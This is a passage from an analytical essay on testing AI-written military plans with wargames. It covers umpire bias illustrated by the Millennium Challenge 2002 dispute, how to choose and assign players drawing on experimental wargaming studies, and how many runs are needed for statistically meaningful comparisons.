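1. List the moves that each plan depends on, and check that the rules cover both lists.
2. Use a table or simulation, with dice, where there are data from outside the game. Searching for ships at night probably qualifies. Play some runs with a different plausible number.
3. Where there are few data, agree on starting odds before the first run. Let an umpire who doesn't know which plan the AI wrote adjust them within a fixed limit, such as 20 percentage points, and write down the reason.
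4. For a move nobody expected, ask neutral experts for separate estimates, reveal them together and use the median. Add the result to the rulebook, so that later runs of both plans use the same odds.
5. Judge the moves again without looking at the first rulings, and count the changes for each plan.

The last step shows how large a lead must be to be meaningful. If a comparison contains 200 rulings and the umpire is about as consistent as Epstein's semi-rigid judges, judging the same moves again would change roughly 6 to 12 of the rulings. With an umpire like his free judges, it would change about 30. If the quarantine is ahead by one shipload of missiles, a second judging could erase that lead, so the evaluator should report a tie. Epstein's figures are for AI judges, and no comparable figure seems to exist for human umpires. An evaluator who uses human umpires has to measure how often their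 rulings change, for instance by giving them a sample of their old cases a few weeks later with the rulings removed.

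## Umpires, sponsors and the Millennium Challenge 2002 dispute

An umpire can rule consistently and still favour the sponsor every time. The best-known dispute over this is about Millennium Challenge 2002, a three-week exercise in which the US military's Joint Forces Command tested new ways of fighting a simulated Middle Eastern enemy. Red sank much of Blue's fleet, the controllers restored it, and Red's commander later called the exercise rigged. Anderson and Dilegge (2015), in *Six Rules for Wargaming*, use it to teach students how not to run a game, though Anderson was on the Red team and isn't neutral.

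Both sides left detailed accounts. Paul Van Riper, the retired Marine lieutenant general who commanded Red, finished his report on 12 August 2002, three days before the exercise ended, and classified it secret. The Pentagon released part of it in 2024, eleven years after Nate Jones requested it, according to the National Security Archive (2024). The generals who ran the exercise gave their account at a press briefing on 17 September 2002.

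### What the command wanted to show

Joint Forces Command wanted American forces to finish in weeks a campaign that would normally take months. Its concept, called Rapid Decisive Operations, relied on two newer ideas. In *effects-based operations*, commanders combine bombing with diplomacy, financial pressure and propaganda, and choose each action for the reaction it should produce in the enemy. *Operational net assessment* is the intelligence work that is supposed to predict those reactions. Analysts pool what the armed services and intelligence agencies know about a country and trace what would follow if Blue cut off, say, its oil revenue. The command also tried out a permanent headquarters team of 55 specialists and a group that linked the commander with civilian departments.

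Congress had required live troops as well as simulation. About 13,500 people took part, at a cost of $250 million, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. General Kernan, who headed the command, expected most of the things it was testing to work and some to fail, according to DVIDS's *Largest Military Experiment to Test Transformation Theories*. Micah Zenko writes in a 2015 history for War on the Rocks that, on the eve of the exercise, Kernan promised "free play" in which Red could win.

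The plan for analysing the results was less open. Van Riper (2002), in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, quotes its definition of success as "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the concept. All four outcomes keep the concept in some form, and the plan named no finding that would count against it. If Blue had lost every battle, the analysts could have recommended a revision and recorded a success.

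Major General Dean Cash, who ran the command's experiments, described a tougher approach at the press briefing, which the Pentagon transcribed as *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He said he wanted concepts to fail, worked hard to make them fail, and gave up on those he couldn't repair. He may well have worked that way, but the definition of success didn't include giving up on a concept.

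### Red's attack

The scenario was set in 2007. Van Riper played a rogue general who controlled the south of a Gulf country. When play began on 24 July, Blue's carrier and amphibious ships were already in the Gulf. Red had planned to oppose their arrival with mines and with missiles fired from merchant ships, but control skipped the 17 days in which those attacks would have taken place.

Blue then gave Red eight demands to meet by 10 a.m. on 27 July, and Van Riper believed Blue would attack at the deadline. He had tried twice to open talks. When more amphibious ships came through the strait early that morning, he decided to strike first, with ships, aircraft and missiles together. He sent his most sensitive orders by courier, and his airfields used signal lights instead of radio to launch aircraft, so Blue had little to intercept.

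Zenko puts the loss at 19 ships. Van Riper writes that his small boats, fishing fleet and captured freighters had "minimal effects", though later accounts emphasize Red's low-tech tricks. A reporter at the September briefing quoted Van Riper as saying cruise missiles did most of the damage.

Blue had been warned in an intelligence summary of 15 July that Red's aircraft seemed to be training to hit a large ship all at once. On 26 July, about two-thirds of the aircraft in Red's plan flew a rehearsal over land, and Blue didn't react.

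A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience in surface ships reviewed the simulated missile hits, and his list of Blue's losses included major warships and four amphibious ships. Control ruled that Blue had lost four ships, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. Technicians then found that a modelling fault had prevented some of Blue's missiles from shooting down air-launched missiles. The officer removed every air-launched hit, and his count fell by one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*. According to Van Riper, control had worked backwards from the minimum number of ships Blue needed to continue, and did the same with air and land forces throughout the exercise.

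### From free play to script

From the start, Control had barred Red from beginning any significant attack between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m. except in response to Blue, because there weren't enough staff to run the game around the clock. Control revised the rule on 28 July and again on 29 July, when the version for land forces let Blue but not Red start a fight at night. Control also refused Red's requests to shoot down a chartered airliner and a tanker aircraft. For the airliner, it explained that the computer handling Blue's deployment schedule didn't have enough memory to change the schedule.

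On 29 July the exercise director began sending instructions to the officer who played Red's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper. Real paratroopers were about to land, and Blue hadn't yet destroyed enough of Red's defences to make the landing plausible. One instruction was for Red's air-defence units to switch on their radars and absorb Blue's strikes. If that didn't clear the way, control would turn the remaining units off. Van Riper stepped down as Red's commander six days into the exercise, according to Zenko.

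After that, control wrote more and more of Red's part:

- On 29 July, Van Riper said he would use sarin, a nerve agent, if Blue invaded the mainland. The director refused, because it didn't fit the character of Red's general. Red asked again on 1 August, and control replied that Blue's response would involve information too highly classified for the exercise.
- On 3 August, Blue's senior mentor, the counterpart of Van Riper on the other side, took over deciding where Red's chemical weapons were.
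- On 5 August, Blue lacked the strength to attack four disputed islands, so control had the garrisons of two of them surrender.
- Blue couldn't find Red's general, so from 5 August control supplied his location every day. Blue's special forces killed him on 9 August, as planned.

Van Riper concluded that the exercise's controllers had predetermined the result from 31 July at the latest, and that the command could present the exercise only as training.

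### The command's case

The command had good reasons for much of this. Kernan told reporters that he had the C-17 transport aircraft for only 36 hours, because the war in Afghanistan needed them. If Red had contaminated the landing area with a long-lasting chemical agent, a real commander would have waited or landed elsewhere. Kernan's troops could do neither, because the exercise had about 17 days and few training areas. His deputy, Vice Admiral Marty Mayer, argued that "certain things are scripted" in any exercise this size, according to the blog post *IX. How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* (2006).

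Kernan also thought the models had exaggerated Red's victory. Live amphibious ships had to stay in set training lanes near the coast, and the software moved the simulated fleet in beside them, though the Navy would normally have fought from beyond the horizon. Technicians also switched off the ships' simulated self-defence systems after these fired at airliners and merchant ships. Removing the air-launched hits from the expert's list did not correct for either problem, so his count may still be too high.

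General Peter Pace, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended reviving the fleet. He said that if Red killed him on the first day, he could either sit idle for 13 days or come back to life and provide 13 more days of experiment. One officer told the New York Times, in a report relayed by Dawn, that the exercise's controllers had constrained both sides.

The command admitted in its report, which Zenko quotes, that control limited Red "to the point where the end state was scripted". Kernan said he regretted using the phrase "free play". Although Blue won, he put forward only two of the four main concepts. He held back effects-based operations and operational net assessment, the two that Van Riper had attacked hardest. He still denied having decided any result beforehand, and he still expected effects-based operations to become the country's way of war. By 30 October the command's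 verdict on that concept was "Needs refinement", according to *X. Did MC 02 validate anything, or was Van Riper right?* (2006), from the same blog. The analysis plan counted refinement as one of four kinds of success.

The explanations for the ban on chemical weapons are weaker because they keep changing. The director cited the general's character, control cited secrecy, and Kernan cited the aircraft schedule. Cash said that this part of the exercise had ended before the weapons came into play, and also that Van Riper hadn't played the character Cash's staff had created. Van Riper replies in his report that he used the character Cash's directorate had developed, and that this character was clearly ready to use chemical weapons if Blue invaded.

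### Which complaints affect the test

Some of Van Riper's complaints show only that the exercise was awkward to run, but others mean that its results can't count as evidence about the concepts it was meant to test.

| Complaint | The command's reason | Does it spoil the test of the concepts? |
|---|---|---|
| Control revived the fleet | It allowed 13 more days of play | No, if the defeat stays in the results |
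| Control cut the count of sunk ships | Modelling faults had inflated Red's success | Partly; the surprise still counts, whatever the number |
| Red couldn't start attacks at night | Too few staff | Yes, because Blue had twelve safer hours a day in a test of speed |
| Red had to let the live landings succeed | Aircraft were available for only 36 hours | Only if someone counts the landings as a success for the concepts |
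| Red couldn't use chemical weapons | Character, secrecy or time | Yes, because Blue was supposed to foresee and prevent such moves |
| Control supplied intelligence that Blue credited to net assessment | None given | Yes |

The revival of the fleet is the most famous complaint and one of the weakest. The blogger, who otherwise sides with Van Riper on the main issue, sees nothing wrong with it. The modelling faults also excuse the Navy, since they make the battle a poor test of how well real warships defend themselves. But they don't explain why Blue's staff missed the rehearsal, when net assessment was meant to predict such an attack. Cash conceded this, telling reporters that the method was meant to reveal everything and "obviously, it failed". He added that Blue's commander had sensed from talking to other commanders that the attack was coming, but his staff had no idea.

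The last complaint in the table is the most damaging, although it gets less attention than the ships. Early in the exercise, Blue planned a special-forces operation against a terrorist group and a fishing company. On 1 August, Blue's commander cited it as proof that net assessment could make a precise raid do the job of large forces. Van Riper reports that the information had come from a special-operations team within control, and that control later worked backwards to connect the plan to the net assessment database. In September, Cash told reporters about a raid that a reluctant commander had chosen because of net assessment. He was probably describing the same operation. If so, the command was citing a success that the umpires had supplied as evidence for its method.

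Even without interference, the exercise couldn't have shown that the new concepts were better than the old ones, because Blue fought the campaign once, using the new methods, and nobody played it with the old ones. Kernan said he would have preferred to test concepts in simulation, where he could stop, reset and play again. He couldn't do that with 13,500 people and borrowed aircraft.

### The umpire as a player

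Downes-Martin's description of the umpire as the dominant player fits how control handled Red's communications in Millennium Challenge. Van Riper had designed Red's communications so that Blue couldn't listen in. Control's intelligence team assumed that once Blue had bombed Red's network, Red would switch to mobile and satellite phones, which Blue could intercept. The team dropped this assumption only after detailed briefings. Until then, the umpires were in effect deciding how Red would communicate, based on what Americans would do.

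These umpires may have been honest. But an umpire who rules on what the enemy "would do" is making a move for the enemy while knowing both sides' plans and what the schedule requires next. Analysts should therefore record the umpires' decisions and reasons as carefully as those of Blue and Red. Van Riper could reconstruct what control had done only because he had kept its e-mails.

Pressure on the umpires usually comes from above. *The Three Witches of War Gaming* (Downes-Martin, 2014) expands on his warning about the game director's superiors, the senior players and the sponsor. They may once have been experts, but years of managing have eroded their skills, past success makes them overconfident about events they don't control, and they have a stake in the answer. He borrows three risk factors from research on scientific fraud: the people involved think they already know the answer, their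 careers depend on it, and nobody expects to repeat the experiment exactly.

Kernan expected most of the concepts tested in Millennium Challenge to work. Cash said the services began to pay attention when they heard that the results would affect their budgets. Nobody was going to spend another $250 million to check those results. This doesn't show that anyone cheated, but a company that sells an AI planning tool and pays for the game that tests it would be in the same position.

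Downes-Martin's evidence is his own experience, and he doesn't name the people or the games. In one major game, a senior officer and the sponsor's representative overruled the director and changed the design halfway through. The analysts lost information the sponsor needed and couldn't compare play before and after the change. In another, a retired three-star officer leading a team redesigned the game during play. Sponsors' staff can also get the question wrong. One staff briefed him on the sponsor's top priority, but the sponsor flatly contradicted them when he insisted on a meeting. These cases don't show how often such interference happens. CNA's *Wargame Pathologies* (2019), which came out of a long discussion with the Naval War College about how professional games fail, includes his list of failures as an appendix.

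His argument that senior players should play the game as designed applies to Van Riper too, since Kernan and Cash complained that he wouldn't. Kernan said Van Riper had declined to hear about control's constraints, and that he "knew exactly when we were going to have to do certain things", which let him threaten the landings at the worst moment. A real enemy wouldn't know that the aircraft had to leave after 36 hours. Van Riper says he had his access to control's data cut off so that he would know only what Red's general could know.

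### Safeguards

Most of the command's practical excuses for restricting Red came from using live forces. An evaluator who tests an AI's quarantine plan against a blockade needs no ships or paratroopers, so it should be easier to let Red play freely. The sponsor still has an interest in the result, but four precautions limit its influence.

Before the first run, the sponsor and the evaluator should sign a document that says which result would count against the plan, what Red may not do and why, and who can change a ruling. It should also describe Red's character, including, for example, whether Red's government would sink a frigate rather than lose face. A regional expert whom the sponsor doesn't employ should settle any dispute. Van Riper and Cash might then have argued about the general in June, before the exercise, instead of in the middle of it. Downes-Martin recommends meeting senior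 players while the game is still being designed, so that the director can use their good ideas and replace anyone who won't accept the design. He also asks the sponsor four questions in person: what do you want, why do you want it, why don't you have it, and when are you leaving your post?

If someone orders a change during play, the director should explain the likely damage, then log who ordered the change and what it did. When the game compares plans, the log should also include the ruling that would otherwise have stood. Suppose each plan gets ten runs, and Blue succeeds in seven with the quarantine and five with the blockade. The log shows that control overrode Red in four of the quarantine's seven successes and in none of the blockade's runs. Without those four runs, the quarantine succeeded in three of six, the same rate as the blockade. That rate may still be too high, because umpires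 tend to step in when Blue is losing. If all four runs would otherwise have failed, the quarantine would have succeeded in three of ten. Its true total is therefore between three and seven, compared with five for the blockade, so the game hasn't shown which plan is better.

Red should be independent. Van Riper was independent in outlook, but the director could go around him because the officer playing his chief of staff took orders from control. Any restriction on Red should go through Red's commander, who can object in writing. Nobody playing Red should have written either plan or depend on the sponsor for their next job. Downes-Martin similarly advises that the director's organisation should have funding the sponsor doesn't control.

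If control has to take over Red's decisions, the run stops being a test at that point, though play can continue for training. By that standard, Millennium Challenge was a short test that Blue lost on 29 July, followed by more than two weeks of rehearsal.

Red's commander and the chief umpire should each be able to add a signed statement to the final report, at the same classification level as the report. Van Riper's statement is a good model because he rated how much each problem affected the test. He called the biased news coverage in the game a minor problem and the loss of a thinking enemy a very significant one. But Kernan wouldn't release the statement before briefing his superiors, and the public had to rely on newspaper quotations for 22 years.

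## Choosing the human players

Red struck first in Millennium Challenge because Van Riper decided to. A more cautious general might have let Blue's deadline pass, and Blue's staff might have left believing they could foresee an attack. Evaluators who test a plan once, against one set of players, can't separate the quality of the plan from the temperament of the players. They can choose players more carefully, and they can use enough of them that their quirks average out.

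### One difference, many groups

In *experimental wargaming*, researchers write two or more versions of a game that differ in a single feature, randomly assign groups of players to them, and compare what the groups do. Because the assignment is random, hot-tempered players are equally likely to end up in any version, so a difference that persists over many groups probably comes from the feature the researchers changed. In the quarantine case, that feature is the plan Blue carries out.

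Lakkaraju, Reinhardt and colleagues (2020) add, in *Experimental Wargames to Address the Complexity—Scarcity Gap*, that different people should be able to play the same game many times. The game should record actions as numbers, the experimenters should not take part in gathering the data, and the scenario needs only as much realism as the research question requires. Few professional games work this way. According to Cohen (2026), in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, the best designers usually treat a game as a very expensive one-time project.

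A survey is the obvious cheaper method. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, recommend wargames to political scientists who study rare events or decisions that are hard to observe. They base their case on *ecological validity*, the degree to which people in a test behave as they would in the real situation. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, lists their four reasons for expecting wargames to have more ecological validity than surveys: the game immerses its players, senior players resemble real decision-makers more than a typical survey sample does, players argue with one another as officials do, and they face the consequences of their decisions. Lin-Greenberg and colleagues invite others to test these claims.

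### Three sets of games

SIGNAL is an online game in which three people each run an invented country on a map of hexagons for five rounds. They score points for building, for gathering resources and for not losing territory, so a player can win without fighting. In each round, players first put tokens on the map and lay cards face down, which gives their rivals a rough idea of what they might do. They then decide which cards to play. The rules determine the result of every move, so there is no umpire. Two of the countries, Green and Purple, have nuclear weapons.

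In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum (2023) used the game to test whether smaller or specialised nuclear weapons make nuclear war more likely. In 209 games, Green and Purple had only large weapons. In the other 216, they also had a precise low-yield weapon and one that disables infrastructure with an electromagnetic pulse. The 1,275 players included subjects from a Berkeley laboratory and workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Converted into percentages, the published estimates show nuclear use in about 73% of games in both versions. Even with 425 games, the data would also fit a true figure of anywhere from 64% to 81% for the second version.

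Reddie and Goldblum then put similar crises to 208 people in a survey. About 33% of those with only large weapons recommended using one, compared with 64% of those who also had the new types. The new weapons had a larger effect in the survey than in the game, and the difference is too large to be explained by chance. One likely reason is that respondents could tick as many options as they liked. Only 9% and 15%, respectively, made nuclear use their top recommendation. Reddie told the World Economic Forum's *Researchers want you to play this game to understand the risks* (2019) that people who answer a survey have "no skin in the game", whereas players have something to win. The effect in the game may also have been smaller because so many SIGNAL games went nuclear anyway, which left the new weapons less room to add to the total. Whatever the reason, an evaluator who asks officials in a survey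 how Red would respond to a quarantine may get a different answer from one who has them play it out in a game.

The International Crisis Wargame used teams of four to six people instead of individuals. Schneider told The Record that groups of this size produce a rich discussion. Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran the game over two years with 580 players in 115 teams, in the United States, Thailand, Norway, Argentina and online. Each team acted as the cabinet of an invented nuclear state whose equally strong neighbour had stirred up an uprising in a border region. A random draw decided whether a team had a secret way to cut off the neighbour's nuclear launch system, and whether it learned that the neighbour had a way to cut off its own. Each team wrote a response plan, then a second one for a crisis in which the neighbour invaded.

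No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis. In the second, 9% did: 21% of the teams with only the cyber weapon, 11% of those with both the weapon and the weakness, and none of the others. At most ten teams used them, so the gap between 21% and 11% reflects the choices of a handful of teams. The absence of nuclear use among teams without the cyber weapon is harder to attribute to chance. The weakness made most teams more careful, although some theorists had expected a state with a vulnerable launch system to strike early out of fear.

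In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) recruited national security practitioners and told them that an enemy had shot down an American military aircraft. The scenarios differed only in whether the aircraft had a crew. He expected teams that lost a drone to feel less anger and less need to weaken the enemy. No team that lost a drone proposed retaliatory strikes and every team that lost a crew did, according to *The Remote Revolution*, the Pardee School's account of his talk at Boston University. One player explained, "If they shot our service members, we retaliate." Lin-Greenberg concedes in War on the Rocks that he had too few games for statistical analysis, but he thinks small numbers can still show a trend. His survey of military officers found a similar pattern.

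Two real incidents also fit the results of Lin-Greenberg's games. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. He opens his article with this contrast and set out to explain it, so it isn't an independent check on his games.

### Officials or students?

Jenny Oberholtzer and colleagues have questioned whether games without senior policymakers can teach us much about national security. Lakkaraju and colleagues reply that this is something to test. Experts and novices both have biases, though perhaps different ones, and novices can still reveal which strategies are possible. Reddie (2024) still listed the choice between elite and non-elite players as an open question. The table shows what can be learned about this choice from SIGNAL and the International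 Crisis Wargame.

| Who plays | What the games show | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| People with national security jobs, or others | In SIGNAL, no clear difference in who used nuclear weapons first; each extra player with such a job raised the odds that a game saw large weapons used by about 40% | Weak, and the two results point to different answers |
| People who know about nuclear issues, or others | In SIGNAL, the odds of using nuclear weapons first were about 26% lower for those who reported such knowledge | Borderline |
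| Women or men | In SIGNAL, women's odds of using them first were about 28% lower | One study, at odds with an earlier survey |
| Military or civilian | Neither study separates them | Unknown |
| Nationality | 29% of players in the International Crisis Wargame weren't American, but there are no separate results for them | Unknown |
| Rank within a team | Players in the International Crisis Wargame chose their own roles | Anecdotes only |
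| Group size | Individuals in SIGNAL, teams of four to six in the International Crisis Wargame; neither study varied it | Unknown |

The positive findings in the SIGNAL rows should be treated with caution. Reddie and Goldblum's full models contain 30 estimates for players' characteristics, of which three are significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce one or two. Their figures on which players ever used nuclear weapons don't help, because they seem to count both nuclear players as users if either one used them.

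The study found no clear difference, but it could have missed one. Across the study, a nuclear-armed player had about a 36% chance of being the first to use nuclear weapons. For players with national security jobs, the data were consistent with a chance anywhere from about 29% to 48%. These were also hardly the people Oberholtzer had in mind, since very few SIGNAL players were over 50. Reddie and Goldblum also cite the political scientist Joshua Kertzer, who found little quantitative evidence of a gap between elites and the public, but his work covers political behaviour in general, not wargames.

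In the survey, people aged 30 or over had about two-thirds lower odds of recommending nuclear use than younger people, but age made no clear difference in the game. An evaluator who rejects students because surveys show them to be more hawkish may be worrying about a difference that shrinks in a game.

The evidence on how group discussion affects players' decisions is only anecdotal. In the International Crisis Wargame, one player reported that the team had overruled and impeached them as head of state for pushing to use nuclear weapons. SIGNAL's players had no teammates to overrule them. But a group could also talk a cautious member into a rash decision. Only a study that gave the same crisis to individuals and teams could show which happens more often.

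In a test of advice, whether students would rank the plans differently from officials matters more than whether officials play better. Green's students predicted decisions fairly well once they acted out the roles, so players without credentials can still be useful. But suppose ministers take two days to authorise warning shots and students take a minute. A quarantine depends on such decisions more than a blockade with standing orders does, so students would make the quarantine look better than it is.

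### Playing a foreign leader

The hardest casting problem is finding people to play an adversary, and these studies hardly address it. SIGNAL's designers invented its countries so that players wouldn't import their views of real ones. Nobody plays the hostile neighbour in the International Crisis Wargame, and the practitioners in Lin-Greenberg's study were responding to the loss of an American aircraft. Lin-Greenberg and colleagues admit that it is difficult to represent an adversary's thinking well enough to draw conclusions from it, and Tecott wants researchers to study the problem.

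A test of the quarantine depends on who plays Red. An American officer who plays a freighter captain may stop when a frigate signals because that's what an American captain would do. The umpires in Millennium Challenge made this kind of mistake when they assumed that Red would switch to phones. Green's students played Syria and Iraq well, but they had written roles and three endings to choose from, and a Red team with a navy has far more decisions it could get wrong.

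Regional specialists are the obvious choice to play Red, but they disagree about the adversary. Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest using several models of an adversary to find strategies that work against a range of them. In the quarantine game, control could tell some Red teams that their government can't survive a public humiliation and others that it wants sanctions lifted above all. If the quarantine succeeds against one kind of government and fails against the other, the AI's advice is only as good as its assessment of the real one, and the leader needs to know that before ordering the quarantine.

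### What being in a game does to people

Players know they are in a game, which affects some of their behaviour. A common worry is that they prefer action to inaction because they've given up a day to play. The evidence for this is mixed. Nuclear weapons were used in 73% of SIGNAL games but in only 9% of plans for the second crisis in the International Crisis Wargame. The two games differ in too many ways for a direct comparison. In SIGNAL, a large weapon destroys six hexagons and may improve the player's score, whereas a cabinet member in the International Crisis Wargame has to defend the idea to four colleagues. Still, such a wide gap suggests that the format can influence the level of violence more than the weapons do.

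The first crisis in the International Crisis Wargame also shows that players can hold back. Most teams relied on diplomacy, sanctions and defensive preparations, which were among the 16 actions they could choose. If a turn sheet has spaces only for ships and missiles, players will probably use them, so the sheet should also offer waiting and negotiating as separate moves.

Players also treat whatever the designers mention as important. Many teams built their plans around a port that appeared only in the briefing booklets. More than 30% of the teams without the cyber weapon wrote one into their second plan, although a handout had told them they had no access to one. Schneider and her colleagues see this as overconfidence in cyber weapons, but the handout may equally have put the idea into players' heads. In a test of two plans, both Blue teams should get the same briefing apart from the plan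 itself. If only the blockade team receives a page about submarines, submarines will be more likely to appear in its runs.

The end of the game can have the same effect. When Reddie and Goldblum excluded the last round, the share of games with nuclear use fell from about 73% to 61% when only large weapons were available and to 66% when the new types were added. So in roughly one game in ten, players used nuclear weapons only in the last round, when nobody could hit back.

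Low stakes are harder to correct. Reddie thinks that clear conditions for winning draw out more honest behaviour than a survey can, but players who lose SIGNAL suffer no real harm. Tecott calls it "a leap" to conclude that players behave as policymakers would with millions of lives at risk. It also isn't obvious whether low stakes make players more or less aggressive. Someone who risks nothing may start a war out of curiosity, or may find it easy to stay calm after a humiliation that would bring down a real government. Thomas Schelling, an economist who took part in Cold War games, recalled players who came to see the crisis as real, or as something that could really happen. His recollection is evidence that immersion is possible, but not of how often it happens.

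Players may also try to please the host. Psychologists call the cues that reveal what a researcher hopes to find *demand characteristics*. Lin-Greenberg's design and the International Crisis Wargame reduce this risk somewhat, because each team saw only one version of the game and couldn't easily work out what the researchers were comparing. The risk is greater in a test of AI advice. If an invitation says that the sponsor has bought an AI planner, some players will want to help it win and others will want to make it look bad. Cohen points out that people bring grudges against the facilitator and preferences for other players, and thinks that this human side helps games mirror real decisions. That is a fair defence of rivalry between ministers, who have grudges in real crises, but not of grudges against the facilitator, which have no counterpart there.

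### Does control cost too much realism?

Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer (2021), in *Wargaming as a Methodology*, write that the "guild-like communities" around wargames have often resisted social science. There is a serious argument for this resistance. To compare 115 teams, the three researchers removed the live opponent and the rulings from the International Crisis Wargame, and an invasion followed no matter what a team had done in the first crisis. Yet the definition of a wargame that Schneider co-wrote with Lin-Greenberg and Pauly requires players to be motivated by consequences. Cohen also objects to the interest in outcomes, arguing that good designers care more about how players reached a decision than about how the game ended.

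Lakkaraju and colleagues answer that an experimental game only has to detect how behaviour changes when one condition changes, and that both versions of the game are equally artificial. Rohrer makes a similar argument about battle plans. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* adds that strict rules don't prevent creativity, and gives chess as an example.

This reply establishes internal validity, meaning that the changed feature caused the difference inside the game. A sponsor choosing between two plans also needs the difference to hold outside the game. Tecott makes a related point against Lin-Greenberg and colleagues, who advise designers to aim for realism rather than prediction. She argues that if a game can reveal what causes people to act as they do, it should also improve forecasts of what they'll do, at least probabilistic ones.

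Testing every plan in the same artificial game can still bias the comparison if the artificiality affects some plans more than others, as it does when the people playing freighter captains know that nobody will drown. An evaluator should therefore concentrate on realism where the plans differ. In the quarantine game, this means a live Red, consequences that carry over from turn to turn, and players who know how merchant captains and their insurers behave. Elaborate maps and invented news bulletins are unnecessary.

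### Recruiting players and assigning them to two plans

Blue's players should resemble the people who would carry out the plan, and Red's should know the government they are playing. Few evaluators can get senior officials for more than a handful of runs, so a reasonable compromise is to play most runs with mid-career staff and graduate students, then repeat a few with officials. If the officials' runs favour the other plan, the evaluator should report both results and check the turn sheets for what the officials knew that the other players didn't.

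Suppose the evaluator can afford twelve runs, six for each plan, with four players on a side.

1. Sort the Blue recruits by background. With 12 naval officers, 12 diplomats and 24 students, each of the twelve teams gets one officer, one diplomat and two students, drawn by lot within each group.
2. Draw lots again to decide which six teams carry out the quarantine. Neither the organisers nor the players choose.
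3. Give each Blue team one plan only. A team that has already played the blockade knows some of Red's tricks.
4. If good Red players are scarce, recruit six Red teams and have each face both plans, against different Blue teams. Three of them meet the quarantine first and three meet the blockade first.
5. Fill the roles inside each team in the same way for both plans, either by lot or by seniority.

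If the same Red teams play against both plans, a reckless team hurts both. But each team also learns from its first game. Reversing the order for half the teams balances this out, unless teams learn more from playing against one plan than the other. The evaluator can check for this by analyzing the first games separately, though that leaves only three runs for each plan.

Dropouts can bias the comparison between plans even when players were assigned at random. Reddie and Goldblum excluded games in which a player left early, which is harmless if people leave for reasons unrelated to how the game is going. But if Blue teams tend to give up when a blockade goes badly, excluding those runs removes the blockade's worst results. The evaluator should count the unfinished runs for each plan and score them as they stood when play stopped.

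Organisers should tell players beforehand that the game compares plans, but not who wrote them or which one the sponsor prefers. After the game, before anyone discusses it, each player should write down what they think the organisers hoped to find. If most of them name the same plan, the evaluator should look for what suggested it, such as a remark in the briefing, and change that before the next run.

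## How many times to run the game

Suppose the evaluator plays the twelve runs, and the quarantine succeeds in four of its six while the blockade succeeds in two. The sponsor will probably call that a win for the AI's advice. Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare small counts, gives a *p*-value of about 0.57. If the two plans were equally good and half of the twelve runs succeeded, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide 57% of the time. With six runs each, even a score of 5 to 1 misses the usual 5% threshold (*p* = 0.08), and getting below it takes a score such as 6 to 1 or 5 to 0.

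### What a number of runs can show

The number of runs needed depends on the true difference between the plans' success rates. The table assumes that the blockade's true success rate is 50% and that the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

| Quarantine's true success rate | Runs needed per plan |
|---|---|
| 60% | 388 |
| 70% | 93 |
| 80% | 39 |
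| 90% | 20 |

Few evaluators can run this many games. Cancian and colleagues kept each run of their Taiwan invasion game to a single day because longer games would have made 24 runs impossible. At one run per working day, 93 runs for each of two plans would take about nine months. Rohrer, who recommends playing battle plans repeatedly, leaves the number of runs to statistical software and doesn't expect wargamers to meet laboratory standards.

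Rare disasters are even harder to rule out. If the quarantine never leads to war in 24 runs, the true rate of war could still be about 12%, since at that rate there is roughly a 5% chance of seeing no wars in 24 runs. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of runs, so showing that the risk is below 1% takes about 300 runs with no wars.

A *p*-value of 0.57 doesn't mean that the plans are equally good. An evaluator who initially considered every success rate equally likely would put the chance that the quarantine does better in this game at about 86% after the 4–2 result. That may be enough for a leader who has to order one of the two plans this week, but not for a company that wants to advertise that its AI beats human planners. Both figures apply only to the game and don't account for errors in its rules.

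### Dice, players, umpires and settings

Runs of the same plan end differently for four main reasons, and simply playing more of them deals with only one.

| Source of variation | In the quarantine game | What averages it out |
|---|---|---|
| Dice | The freighter rolls a 12 one night and an 8 the next | More runs |
| Players | One Red admiral is reckless | More teams; extra runs by the same team mostly repeat its habits |
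| Umpires | One umpire is optimistic about boarding ships | More umpires; having the same one judge again deals only with the noise floor |
| Scenario settings | Red's missiles hit 25% of the time instead of 6% | Runs with different settings |

Dice alone can matter a great deal. In the invasion game, control rolled a 20-sided die for each salvo of about 25 supersonic missiles fired at a group of warships. A roll of 1 to 6 meant no hits, and a 20 destroyed the whole group. Cancian and colleagues give an example in which 24 Chinese bombers fire four salvoes at three American ships, roll 13, 3, 15 and 2, and score three hits. In about 19% of such attacks, at least one roll would be a 20, which would destroy all three ships.

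To see how the sources combine, imagine playing the two plans in pairs of runs and measuring the gap between their scores out of 100. Suppose luck typically shifts the gap by 15 points in any one pair, the choice of team by 10, the umpire by 5 and the scenario settings by 8. These figures are invented. If the four are independent, the typical error in the average gap is the square root of

15²/pairs + 10²/teams + 5²/umpires + 8²/settings

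With 24 pairs, four teams, one umpire and one set of assumptions, the error is about 11 points. Running ten times as many pairs with everything else unchanged reduces it only to 10.7. Spreading the original 24 pairs over 12 teams, three umpires and six sets of assumptions reduces it to 6.

Statisticians describe the effect of reusing teams with the within-team correlation, which is 0 if two runs by the same team are no more alike than runs by different teams, and 1 if they are identical. If *N* runs come from teams that play *m* runs each and the correlation is *r*, the runs are worth about

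*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. With 24 runs by four teams, *m* is 6. If *r* is 0.3, the runs count as 24 / 2.5, or about 10. Twelve teams playing twice each would bring the figure to about 18. An evaluator who reports "24 runs" should therefore also report the number of teams.

### When every run agrees

A set of games that all favour the same plan can be weaker evidence than it looks, because the games may all be wrong in the same way. A "game" here means a complete test with its own designers, rules and players, so the twelve runs above count as one game. For illustration, assume that a game picks the better plan 62% of the time, which is the share of decisions that Green's role-players forecast correctly. Nobody has measured the rate for plans.

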